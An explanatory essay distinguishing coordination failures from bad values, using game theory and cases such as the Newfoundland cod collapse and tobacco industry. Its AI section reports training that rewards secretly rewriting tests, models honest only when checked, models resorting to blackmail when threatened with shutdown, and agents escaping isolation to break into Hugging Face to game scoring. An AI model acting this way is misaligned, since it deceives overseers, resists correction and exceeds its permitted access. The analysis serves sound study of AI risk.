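# Coordination failure and bad values as causes of large-scale harm

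## Two ways that large harms come about

Large-scale harms, such as those from wars, ruined fisheries and dangerous technologies, have broadly two kinds of causes. In some cases, the people responsible want the harm or do not care about the victims. In others, each party acts sensibly given its own situation, but together they produce a result that all of them dislike. Economists and political scientists developed a theory of such traps in the decades after 1950, and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it. The distinction between the two causes matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

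Here are two ways the fish in a lake might die. In the first, a landowner deliberately kills them by poisoning the water, because he wants the villagers to leave so that he can buy the shore cheaply. In the second, forty households live on the shore and fish in the lake. Each lets its waste run into the water because a septic tank costs money and one household's waste makes no visible difference. The combined waste kills the fish, and all forty households regret it.

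An agent's values are what it wants for its own sake, including how much weight it gives to the welfare of others. The landowner's values differ from those of the people he affects in a way that leads him to harm them. This is value misalignment, a term that applies to people, organisations and AI systems. The forty households are in a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another one they could reach by acting together. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party's own incentives lead the group to such an outcome.

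A replacement test helps to tell the causes apart. Replacing the landowner with a kinder man would save the fish, but replacing one of the forty families with a kinder family on the same budget would not. A free public sewer would protect the lake from the households, but the landowner has no use for a sewer and would find another way to harm the lake. Real cases are often less clear, and a harm may depend on both the people and the situation.

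### A trap that trust cannot open

Game theory can describe the households' problem precisely. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number representing how much the player wants that outcome, all things considered. In a two-farm version of the lakeside example, North and South can each treat their waste or dump it. The first number in each cell is North's payoff and the second is South's.

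| | South treats | South dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **North treats** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North dumps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South treats its waste, North gets 3 by treating and 5 by dumping, since dumping gives it a fairly clean lake and no bill. If South dumps, North gets 0 by treating (it pays the bill and the lake is foul anyway) and 1 by dumping. Dumping is better for North whatever South does, which makes it North's dominant choice. South faces the same payoffs, so both dump and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by treating. Mutual dumping is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

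This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any four payoffs produce it as long as temptation (here 5) beats mutual cooperation (3), which beats mutual defection (1), which beats the lone cooperator's payoff (0). Each player has to know only its own payoffs, so the result doesn't depend on suspicion or misunderstanding. The players don't have to be selfish either. The payoffs can represent any goals, and people who rationally pursue those goals individually may still all do worse than they could have done. A farm that cared about its neighbour would have different payoffs, and how much care it would take to remove the dilemma is a separate calculation.

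Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on strategy at the Rand Corporation, usually get credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into steady defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this proved nothing about a single play, because a player who expects another round can reward or punish the other's last move. For the same reason, the simple table is a limited guide to rivals who deal with each other for years.

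To escape this outcome, the two farms need something that changes the payoffs. A promise isn't enough, because even if South swears to treat its waste and North believes it, North still does best by dumping and collecting 5. A fine of 2.5 for dumping reduces a farm's payoff from 5 to 2.5 if it dumps while the other treats, and from 1 to −1.5 if both dump. Treating is then the better choice whatever the other farm does, so both farms get 3 and neither pays the fine. With a fine of only 1.5, a farm would still rather dump if its neighbour treats (3.5 against 3), but would rather treat if its neighbour dumps (0 against −0.5). Each farm then wants to be the one that dumps while the other treats, which game theorists call chicken. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) similarly prescribed laws or taxes for polluted water that make it cheaper to treat waste than to discharge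 it.

### A trap that trust can open

The stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, looks similar but works quite differently. Two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, or either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
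|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither choice dominates, because a hunter who expects the other to join should go for the stag, and one who expects to be alone should go for the hare. The game therefore has two equilibria. Both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag, but they can still fail to reach it. If the partner turns up with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the odds are even should take the hare.

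The hunters can fix this without changing the payoffs. If each becomes confident that the other will come, both will come. Neither then has a reason to cheat, because leaving the stag for a hare would lower the deserter's payoff by 1, whereas breaking the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma above raised it by 2. So a promise, a visible commitment or a reliable look at what the other side is doing can be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma or assurance game.

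Even trust alone can be a lot to ask. Suppose ten hunters must all hold their posts to catch the stag, and each is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the others. For any one hunter, the chance that the other nine all hold is only about 39 per cent. That is far below the three-quarters threshold, so the sensible choice is to hunt hares.

The broad definition of coordination failure covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because in both the parties end up with an outcome they all like less than one they could have reached together. Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, object to treating the prisoner's dilemma as a problem of cooperation at all, because its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium and so the "problem" has no solution. Their objection shows why the two games need different remedies. The prisoner's dilemma calls for new incentives,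 while the assurance game calls for assurance that the others will cooperate. Players given that assurance in a true prisoner's dilemma learn only that they can safely defect.

### Externalities and plain error

A great deal of harm that people put down to bad coordination comes from parties who are coordinating very well. Suppose North and South agree to pipe all their waste into the river that drains the lake. The lake recovers and both farms are happy. A town downstream, which nobody consulted, now has the waste. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no say in the decision. (Economists often use the word more widely, for any cost that one party's choice puts on another, and in that sense the farms were already imposing externalities on each other.)

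Cartels are the standard case. In *collective action*, an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) quotes Adam Smith's remark that when people of the same trade meet, the talk ends in "a conspiracy against the public". Two large firms that agree on a high price have solved their own collective action problem, but their customers pay more as a result, and better coordination between the firms would make the harm worse. The customers share an interest in stopping them but are too many to organise.

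Whether a harm counts as an externality or a coordination failure can depend on which parties are included. If the town could pay the farms enough to stop and still come out ahead, then the farms and the town are missing an outcome they would all prefer. Without such a deal, the farms prefer things as they are, and only a rule or the farms' concern for the town protects it.

In plain error, the agents' values and incentives are both fine, but their beliefs are wrong. For example, the farms might treat their waste with a compound that they think is harmless but that poisons the fish. Nobody wanted this or profits from it, so a farm that learns the truth will stop using the compound, whatever its neighbour does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same information would change nothing, because both farms already know that their waste is killing the lake.

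The stag hunt is closer to error, since its outcome depends on what the hunters believe about each other. But two hunters who both hunt hare may not have misunderstood anything, because each correctly expects the other to hunt hare. In that case there is no mistake to correct, and the hunters need a reason to change their expectations together.

### Hardin, Olson and Schelling

Hardin opened his 1968 article with the nuclear arms race. He quoted two weapons policy advisers who saw military power rising on both sides while national security fell, and who thought science and technology offered no solution. His main example, taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore adds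 an animal.

Taken literally, those figures don't produce a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 cancel out. The total loss has to exceed the gain. Suppose ten herdsmen use a pasture that is already full, and each further animal earns its owner 1 but causes a loss of 2, shared equally among all ten. The owner bears 0.2 of that loss and comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 2, for a net loss of 1.

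Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He had no faith in appeals to conscience because he thought voluntary taxes favour people without one. The article has drawn tens of thousands of citations for its pasture example, although it mainly argued for coercive limits on how many children people have. It was also too pessimistic. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can run a commons successfully when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and members can monitor one another and punish violations in proportion to the offence.

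Three years before Hardin, Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, disputed the common assumption that groups with a shared interest will act on it. A farmer gains from a tariff on imported grain whether or not he pays dues to the lobby that wins it, and his dues alone will almost never determine whether it wins, so he doesn't pay. Olson argued that this happens even when the whole group agrees on the common good and how to get it, so the problem is distinct from a disagreement over values. He thought a group could overcome it if the group was small enough for each member to receive a good part of the benefit from its own effort. A group could also use what he called selective incentives, which are rewards and penalties that reach only those who do or don't contribute, such as a union's power to make membership a condition of the job.

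The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Olson's preface names as his most helpful critic, extended the analysis in 1960 and 1973 to many players who each face a yes-or-no choice that affects the rest. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, concludes from Schelling's work that people can fall into these traps while understanding them perfectly, and that the pull to defect often grows with the number of players. In the pasture example, if there are two herdsmen, an extra animal leaves its owner no better off, because his half of the damage equals his gain. If there are a thousand, his share of the damage is so small that he keeps 99.8% of the gain.

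Dasdan also offers a checklist for what he calls structural tragedies. It requires several independent actors, a choice that harms the others, a dominant incentive to make that choice, a better outcome if everyone refrains, and some obstacle to enforcing that restraint. The list is useful but narrower than the broad sense of coordination failure. It excludes the stag hunt, where no choice is dominant, so anyone who used it alone would miss the traps that are easiest to escape.

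### Accidents, misuse and structure

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" made traps of this sort familiar to many people who worry about AI, but the vocabulary that researchers now argue over comes from a later paper, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Analysts at the time divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which people use AI unethically (for instance, to fake a video or guide a homemade drone bomb), and accidents, in which systems behave in ways nobody intended (as when a self-driving car misreads the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the machine or the machine that failed. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the environment and incentives in which people build and use the technology.

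Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the two authors concede, so the case is more useful as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof of one.

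AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to find hidden missiles and submarines, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The war that followed could be fought without any AI systems.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her in time for emergency braking, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

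People who think about misuse ask what would have happened with a better-behaved user, and people who think about accidents ask about a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view starts from the assumption that in many situations, changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. This is the replacement test with the agents swapped and the situation held fixed. The assumption needs checking case by case. If those engineers had left the brake on, that pedestrian would probably have lived, but the structural claim is that the next team under the same pressure would create a similar risk.

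The three labels of misuse, accidents and structure match only loosely with bad values, error and coordination failure as causes. Among the structural effects of AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe list monopolies and the loss of privacy, but firms that profit from either have no reason to regret the outcome, so those harms are closer to externalities. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns against treating structure as a separate category. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so asking what share of AI risk is "structural" makes little sense. In a later comment, the post's author says that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

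The word also affects who gets the blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes while calling them accidents. A reader of the *Clarifications* post similarly complains that the engineers in the Uber case must have realised the car would be less safe but put its looks first, perhaps telling themselves that their jobs left them no choice. Another comment there borrows a finer scale from the law, which runs from intent through harm as a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance of harm, and negligence about a chance one should have known, to true accident. Engineers who disable an emergency brake knowing what it is for come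 somewhere near recklessness on that scale, and they are still responsible for the choice even though the pressure they were under explains it.

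## What counts as bad values

People call values bad both when someone is indifferent to harming others and when he enjoys it, but these two kinds of people respond differently to bribes and threats. The landowner who poisoned the lake was indifferent. He wanted the villagers' land cheaply and didn't consider what would happen to them. If they had offered him the shore at a low enough price, he would have left the fish alone. A man who poisoned the lake because he enjoyed watching them go hungry would do the same damage, but no price would satisfy him.

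Part of the difference is the weight *w* that an agent gives to harm to others, relative to harm to itself. If an action brings the agent a gain *G* and does harm *H* to others, the agent acts whenever *G* is larger than *w* × *H*. Someone who cares about strangers as much as about himself has a *w* of 1. The landowner's *w* is 0, so he acts for any gain. If *w* is below zero, the agent counts the harm as a gain and will accept some loss to cause it.

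### Malice, fanaticism, indifference and ambition

Writers on the subject use "malevolence" to cover more than malice in the strict sense, where harm is the aim. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) bases its definition on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Sadists take pleasure in other people's pain. Psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, which is close to a *w* of 0. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, and narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. The traits tend to occur together, and people can have each of them to different degrees. For example, many people enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but few would enjoy watching torture.

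Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits to an extreme degree and that this contributed to the atrocities under their rule. They admit that the evidence is weak, partly because historians look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Their better evidence is a comparison with autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who also held great power but used it much less destructively. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet Union that Gorbachev took over was very different from Stalin's. Althaus and Baumann accept that many wars and atrocities would happen even without malevolent leaders.

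A leader's account of his own motives is not much help in judging his values, because a malevolent person with good self-control can pass for a selfless visionary, as many dictators did. Most research on psychopaths has studied prison inmates, so it mostly covers people who were caught.

Fanatics do harm for the sake of a cause and may have none of these traits. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives three marks of fanaticism: absolute certainty, a division of the world into good people and evil ones, and a willingness to use any means. Malevolent people are usually self-centred, but many fanatics are prepared to die for their cause, so a threat that would deter a selfish tyrant may not deter a fanatic.

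Fanaticism also resembles plain error in that fanatics often act on false beliefs. But the farms that were unknowingly poisoning their fish would stop once they learned the truth, whereas a fanatic treats the correction itself as evil. The line between fanaticism and malice isn't firm either. As *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out, fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and harm is then part of their aim.

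The fanaticism essay counts fanatical ideology as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to greed and geopolitical competition, respectively. The count covers only intentional mass killing and leaves out accidental famines and epidemics, because the essay is about what the killers wanted. The count therefore can't show whether bad values do more harm than coordination failures, which often kill people without anyone intending it.

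One reader of the essay objects that the Mongols conquered without much ideology, and that ideology often just rides along on conflicts that would have happened anyway. A reply in the same discussion says that "pure conquerors", unlike fanatics, would in principle be open to compromise. (Telling a conqueror from a state that arms out of fear is a separate problem.)

The Congo shows that indifference can kill on the same scale as hatred. Indifference is also the easiest of these motives to influence from outside. Someone who does not care about the victims will still respond to a large enough fine, because he harms them only for gain.

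The desire for power or status causes a different difficulty, because rank is limited. Suppose the two farms from the prisoner's dilemma now care only about being ahead of each other, not about their own payoffs. A farm that dumps while its neighbour treats is 5 ahead. If both treat or both dump, neither is ahead. Dumping is still each farm's best choice, but neither would gain from an agreement to treat. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a coordination failure, since there is no outcome that both farms prefer to both dumping. Most ambitious people want other things besides rank, so they usually have something to bargain over, although competition can itself make people care more about winning.

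### When the agent is an AI system

Developers shape an AI system's values by training it rather than writing them in line by line. They score its behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is an imperfect measure of what they want. Suppose a developer scores a programming assistant on whether its code passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 80 per cent of the time, but secretly rewriting the tests works every time. Training on that score alone favours rewriting the tests, although nobody at the company wanted that.

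A system can also learn the wrong thing even when its answers are scored correctly. If a supervisor checks every answer during training, a system that has learned to be honest will get the same scores as one that has learned to be honest only when checked, and the two will behave differently only once the checking stops.

In both cases the result can be value misalignment. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it steers towards it in many different circumstances and finds another route when one is blocked, whether or not it feels anything.

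*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) dates the idea to at least the early 2000s. A well-known thought experiment from that time imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which harms people because it pursues that goal so effectively. Like the landowner, the machine gives people a weight of zero without hating them, so indifference is the human vice that carries over most directly to AI. Malice carries over less easily, because developers have little reason to reward an AI for causing suffering.

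Sornette and colleagues think it is a mistake to explain what AI systems do by bad motives. Language models learn from the written record of human dealings, which is mostly cooperative but also contains many threats, ultimatums and unequal treaties. In simulated tests, researchers gave leading models conflicting goals or threatened to shut them down, and many resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, even after acknowledging that this was unethical. In Sornette and colleagues' view, the models were reproducing what people do under similar pressure, without malign intent.

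They may well be right about intent, but values are still part of the explanation. A person who turns to blackmail only when cornered still gives less weight to the victim's interests than someone who would refuse even then. Models from several companies behaved alike, which is some evidence that the situation was to blame, but it is weaker evidence because the models all learned from much the same human writing.

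A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and a flaw in the model's values will be present in all of them, whereas a human conspirator has to find recruits. On the other hand, developers can retrain a model, while Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolence in people.

### Applying the replacement test

The replacement test involves imagining different agents in the same situation, then the same agents in a different situation. If only the change of agents would prevent the harm, the cause is the original agents' values, and if only the change of situation would, the cause is the situation. Often either change would be enough, which means the harm depended on both the values and the situation.

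Swapping the people or the situation is informative only if the change is modest, because almost any harm would disappear if saints replaced the people or a police officer watched each of them. The replacements should be people who could realistically have had the same job, and the new situation should have been achievable at the time.

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of bad values. On 20 March 1995, this apocalyptic Japanese sect released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Other small sects have faced disappointments without making nerve gas, so the attack very probably would not have happened under different leaders.

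Circumstances played some part in Aum Shinrikyo's violence. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* says that the group turned to more violent means after it failed to gain influence through elections. But Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not put the group off. It sprayed botulinum toxin near Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace, but the toxin turned out to be harmless. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood and killed only some pets and birds.

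Until 1977, the cod fishery off Newfoundland was a shared resource like Hardin's pasture. Foreign trawlers crowded the grounds in the 1960s, and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, only 3 to 5 per cent of the stock was usually outside that line. One government now set the quota for nearly all the fish, but the stock still collapsed. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992. The closure affected some 19,000 fishermen and plant workers.

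Much of the explanation is that scientists had overestimated the stock. Managers aimed to let boats take about 16 per cent of the fishable cod each year. In January 1989 government scientists reported that the stock was only two-thirds the size they had estimated in 1987, and that meeting the target would require a quota of 125,000 tonnes. Boats had landed 269,000 tonnes the year before. By that estimate, they had been taking about a third of the fishable stock, twice what managers intended.

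Error can't explain what happened next, because the fisheries minister now had the corrected figures. The minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Boats caught about 253,000 tonnes that year, twice what the scientists had advised. In 1990 an independent panel urgently called for deeper cuts, but the minister refused because of the hardship they would cause.

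Later assessments also blame several causes. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Northern Cod* (2005) lists overestimated stocks, foreign overfishing, misreported catches and politicians' failure to act on warnings. Some scientists suspected unusually cold water, but Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021), in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, note that similar cold between the 1850s and the 1930s had no visible effect on catches. They estimate that the stock could have supported about 200,000 tonnes a year if Canada had not subsidised a new trawler fleet that continued the overfishing.

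Replacing a few fishermen with more public-spirited ones would have changed little, because other boats would have used up the quota, but a different minister might have made a real difference. The committee points out that Norway faced a similar crisis in the late 1980s and cut its quotas sharply as soon as scientists raised the alarm, despite protests from fishermen. But Norway and Canada differed in more than their politicians, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

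The minister cared about the people of Newfoundland and was protecting their jobs, but he gave too little weight to whether the same people would have jobs a few years later. Everyone whose livelihood depended on a boat or a plant had reason to press him to put the present first. The cod collapse therefore came from a mixture of error, political pressure and short-sightedness, not malice. Canada reopened the commercial fishery after 32 years, but according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery*, the government's assessment in March 2025 found the stock still badly depleted.

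The American tobacco industry knew a good deal about the harm it was doing. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the leading cigarette companies met in New York and agreed on a joint public relations campaign. For decades, the companies publicly disputed dangers that their own researchers recognised. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had defrauded the public.

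One honest executive might have achieved little, since smokers could switch to a rival brand that still sounded reassuring. The industry resembled the forty households on the lake in this respect, but the households regretted the dead fish, while the companies had no reason to regret a successful deception. The companies had coordinated well, and in doing so they harmed their customers. Removing the competition wouldn't have helped, because a cigarette monopoly would have had just as much reason to hide the evidence.

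The threat of paying for the damage did change behaviour, as it would for an agent indifferent to the harm. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major tobacco companies and the least able to afford the lawsuits against it, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive.

In the fourth case the agents were AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

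Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could get a passing mark anyway, a goal nobody had given them.

Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest, which is the sacrifice Olson's farmer refuses to make for his lobby. This was therefore not a coordination failure among the agents, and their success at cooperating made the harm worse, as it does in a cartel.

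Solvable tasks would have given the agents less reason to cheat, and proper isolation would have stopped them from organising, so these changes might well have prevented the break-in. But the agents' values mattered too. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the activity as unethical and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack quickly took part. The *Brief independent investigation* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part in it.

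That refusal shows that the situation didn't force anyone to act as they did, but a single case can't show how a better-trained model would have behaved. With AI, researchers can run the replacement test as an experiment, which they can't do with a fisheries minister. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators to be able to rerun the models from such incidents in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

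Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" in an essay that September. "Devoted" is fair, since some of them readily sacrificed their own results. The rest of the description fits less well, because they were seeking information about a scoring system, not trying to destroy an evil enemy.

### Who counts as reasonable

Accounts of coordination failure usually assume that the parties have reasonable aims. Suppose a developer racing to build a powerful AI system believes that going ahead carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and goes ahead because it doesn't want to lose. Whether the developer has bad values or is a reasonable party in a coordination failure depends on how much weight it gives to other people and on what it believes would happen if it stopped.

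If the developer's leader cares only about himself, he will accept a 10 per cent chance of dying if losing the race would be more than a tenth as bad for him as death. Someone who has staked a fortune and a life's work on winning might feel that losing would be that bad. If he gives everyone equal weight, the same gamble is a 10 per cent chance of killing roughly 8 billion people, or 800 million deaths on average, and he will accept it only if losing the race would be worse than that.

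These figures assume that nobody dies if the developer stops. If a rival is certain to build an equally dangerous system, stopping saves no one, because the risk is 10 per cent either way. If the rival has only a one in two chance of going ahead, the risk after stopping is 5 per cent, so racing adds 5 points, or 400 million expected deaths. And if the rival is certain to go ahead and is so careless that its system carries a 20 per cent risk, building first halves the risk. This leaves out the possibility that racing makes the rival more careless. The same values can therefore justify either stopping or racing, depending on what the developer believes about the rival.

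Beliefs about what would happen after losing also matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI may leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless", and he proposes slowing down. Althaus and Baumann consider a permanent world dictatorship under a malevolent ruler an existential catastrophe in its own right. Someone who thinks losing would probably lead to such a dictatorship could accept a large risk out of concern for others.

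Such beliefs are also convenient for anyone who only wants to win. Althaus and Baumann cite research linking psychopathic and related traits to extreme risk-taking, and expect malevolent people in charge of an AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs. Accepting a 10 per cent risk is therefore some evidence of bad values, but not much unless we know what the person believed and why. What the leaders of actual AI companies believe is a separate question.

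The word "reasonable" therefore needs a definition. If it means only that agents pursue their own goals consistently, then a sect that patiently moves from failed germ weapons to nerve gas may qualify, and the word no longer distinguishes traps from bad values. A standard that requires giving every stranger as much weight as oneself would exclude almost everyone, so nearly every harm would count as a case of bad values.

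A workable standard lies between these and has two parts. First, the risk must still seem worth taking for the people who would bear it when the agent disregards its own profit and prestige. Second, well-informed people with no stake in the race could accept the beliefs behind the decision on the evidence. A developer fails the first part if it takes a 10 per cent risk for money or glory, and the second if it assumes that its rival will never stop without trying to find out. A developer with good evidence that a rival will go ahead at equal or greater risk passes both, but it should be willing to stop if it could verify that the rival had stopped too.

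## How good must values be to escape a trap?

The two farms in the prisoner's dilemma both dump their waste because each considers only its own payoff. Suppose instead that each farm also counts its neighbour's payoff, with a weight *a* relative to its own. This is the weight *w* from the case of the landowner, applied to gains as well as harms. A farm is selfish if *a* is 0, and values its neighbour's payoff as much as its own if *a* is 1. A farm that resents its neighbour has a negative *a*, and some models of AI races include hostility between developers in a similar way.

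### The two farms again

North now judges each outcome by its own payoff plus *a* times South's:

| | South treats | South dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **North treats** | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
| **North dumps** | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If South dumps, North prefers to treat when 5*a* > 1 + *a*, or *a* > 1/4. If South treats, North prefers to treat only when 3 + 3*a* > 5, or *a* > 2/3. The same thresholds apply to South.

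If two farmers each care about the other less than 1/4 as much as about themselves, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. At one fifth, for example, both will dump, just as two selfish farmers would.

When *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game becomes chicken, as it did with the fine of 1.5, and each farm wants to be the only one that dumps. Suppose *a* is 1/2 and neither farm can tell what the other will do. In equilibrium, each treats its waste two-thirds of the time. Both dump one time in nine, and each farm gets about 2.6 on average, compared with 1 when both were selfish and 3 if both always treated. So concern can still do a lot of good when it is too weak to guarantee cooperation.

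Above 2/3, treating is better whatever the other farm does, and the dilemma is gone.

The same steps work for any prisoner's dilemma. Let the payoffs be *T* for temptation, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for the lone cooperator. Cooperating with a defector is worthwhile when *a* is above (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*), and cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile when *a* is above (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). The top of each fraction is how much the player loses by cooperating, and the bottom is how much the other player gains. Very little concern is needed if the player loses little by cooperating and the other player gains a great deal.

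*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures this differently, as the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. For the two farms, that multiple is 2. Each farm then counts its own payoff three times and its neighbour's twice, which is equivalent to an *a* of 2/3.

### Larger groups

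Suppose that a contribution costs the contributor *c* and gives *b* to each of *n* people, including the contributor. The contributor loses *c* − *b* overall, and the others gain (*n* − 1)*b* between them. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when

*a* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / ((*n* − 1)*b*).

If a contribution costs 10 and gives everyone 1, *a* has to be at least 0.47 in a group of 20, 0.09 in a group of 100, and 0.009 in a group of 1,000. A contribution in a large group helps so many people that even slight concern for each of them can add up to more than the cost.

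Scott Alexander calls traps of this kind Moloch. One reply to his essay about them is that he assumes people are completely selfish, and that the traps look much less hopeless if people are only 95 per cent selfish. On this view, a little concern for others is enough to make us want to build the institutions that solve our collective problems.

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. A filter costs its owner $300 a month and raises every farm's profit by $1 a month, including the owner's. By the formula, a farmer will install one if his *a* is at least 299/999, or about 0.3. A farmer with an *a* of 0.05 won't, because he values the $300 filter at only about $51. At that level of concern, the lake would need about 6,000 farms, all gaining $1 from every filter, before anyone bought one. The reply to Alexander relies here on a contract rather than on kindness. The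 contract binds the farmers only if all of them sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it, which makes this solution much closer to Hardin's mutual coercion than to a change in values.

The formula also assumes that *b* stays the same as the group grows. This is true of clean air, since one person's breathing it leaves no less for others, but not of the pasture where each extra animal earns its owner 1 and does 2 of damage, shared equally. With ten herdsmen, one who holds back loses 0.8 and saves the others a total of 1.8, so he needs an *a* of 0.44. With a thousand, he loses 0.998 and saves the others 1.998, so he needs an *a* of almost 0.5, which makes the problem slightly harder in the larger group. Apt and Schäfer find the same pattern in a game where an organiser multiplies everyone's contributions and divides the result evenly. They note that experimental economists have also seen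 more free-riding in larger groups.

The result is even bleaker for a commons where each user chooses how much to take. The resource becomes less valuable to everyone as total use rises, and is worth nothing at full use. In this game, no *a* below 1 makes the best outcome an equilibrium. At the ideal level of use, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total benefit but makes the taker better off, so anyone who favours himself at all will take more.

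But this result sounds worse than it is, because it covers only what it takes to reach the best possible outcome. Ten selfish users of such a commons would take 91 per cent of it, when the ideal is 50 per cent, and would get a third of the possible value. If each cared about the others half as much as about himself, they would take 65 per cent and get 92 per cent of the possible value. Even an *a* of 0.05 would raise the share of possible value they get from 33 to 44 per cent. So a little concern helps a little when people can cooperate by degrees, and the reply to Alexander is partly right.

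The formula's most important assumption is that each contribution makes a difference on its own. Suppose the fish in the lake with forty households survive only if at least thirty households buy a septic tank. A tank costs 300, and living fish are worth 100 to each household. If exactly 29 others have bought tanks, the next tank saves the fish for everyone, and an *a* of just over 0.05 is enough to justify buying it. If only ten others have bought tanks, one more won't save the fish, so no amount of concern for the neighbours makes it worth buying.

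A household that doesn't know how many others will buy has to multiply the benefit by the chance that its own tank will be decisive. Even if it values every neighbour as much as itself, buying is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 7.5 per cent. Concern for others has turned the households' problem into an assurance problem.

### Good people who still do worse

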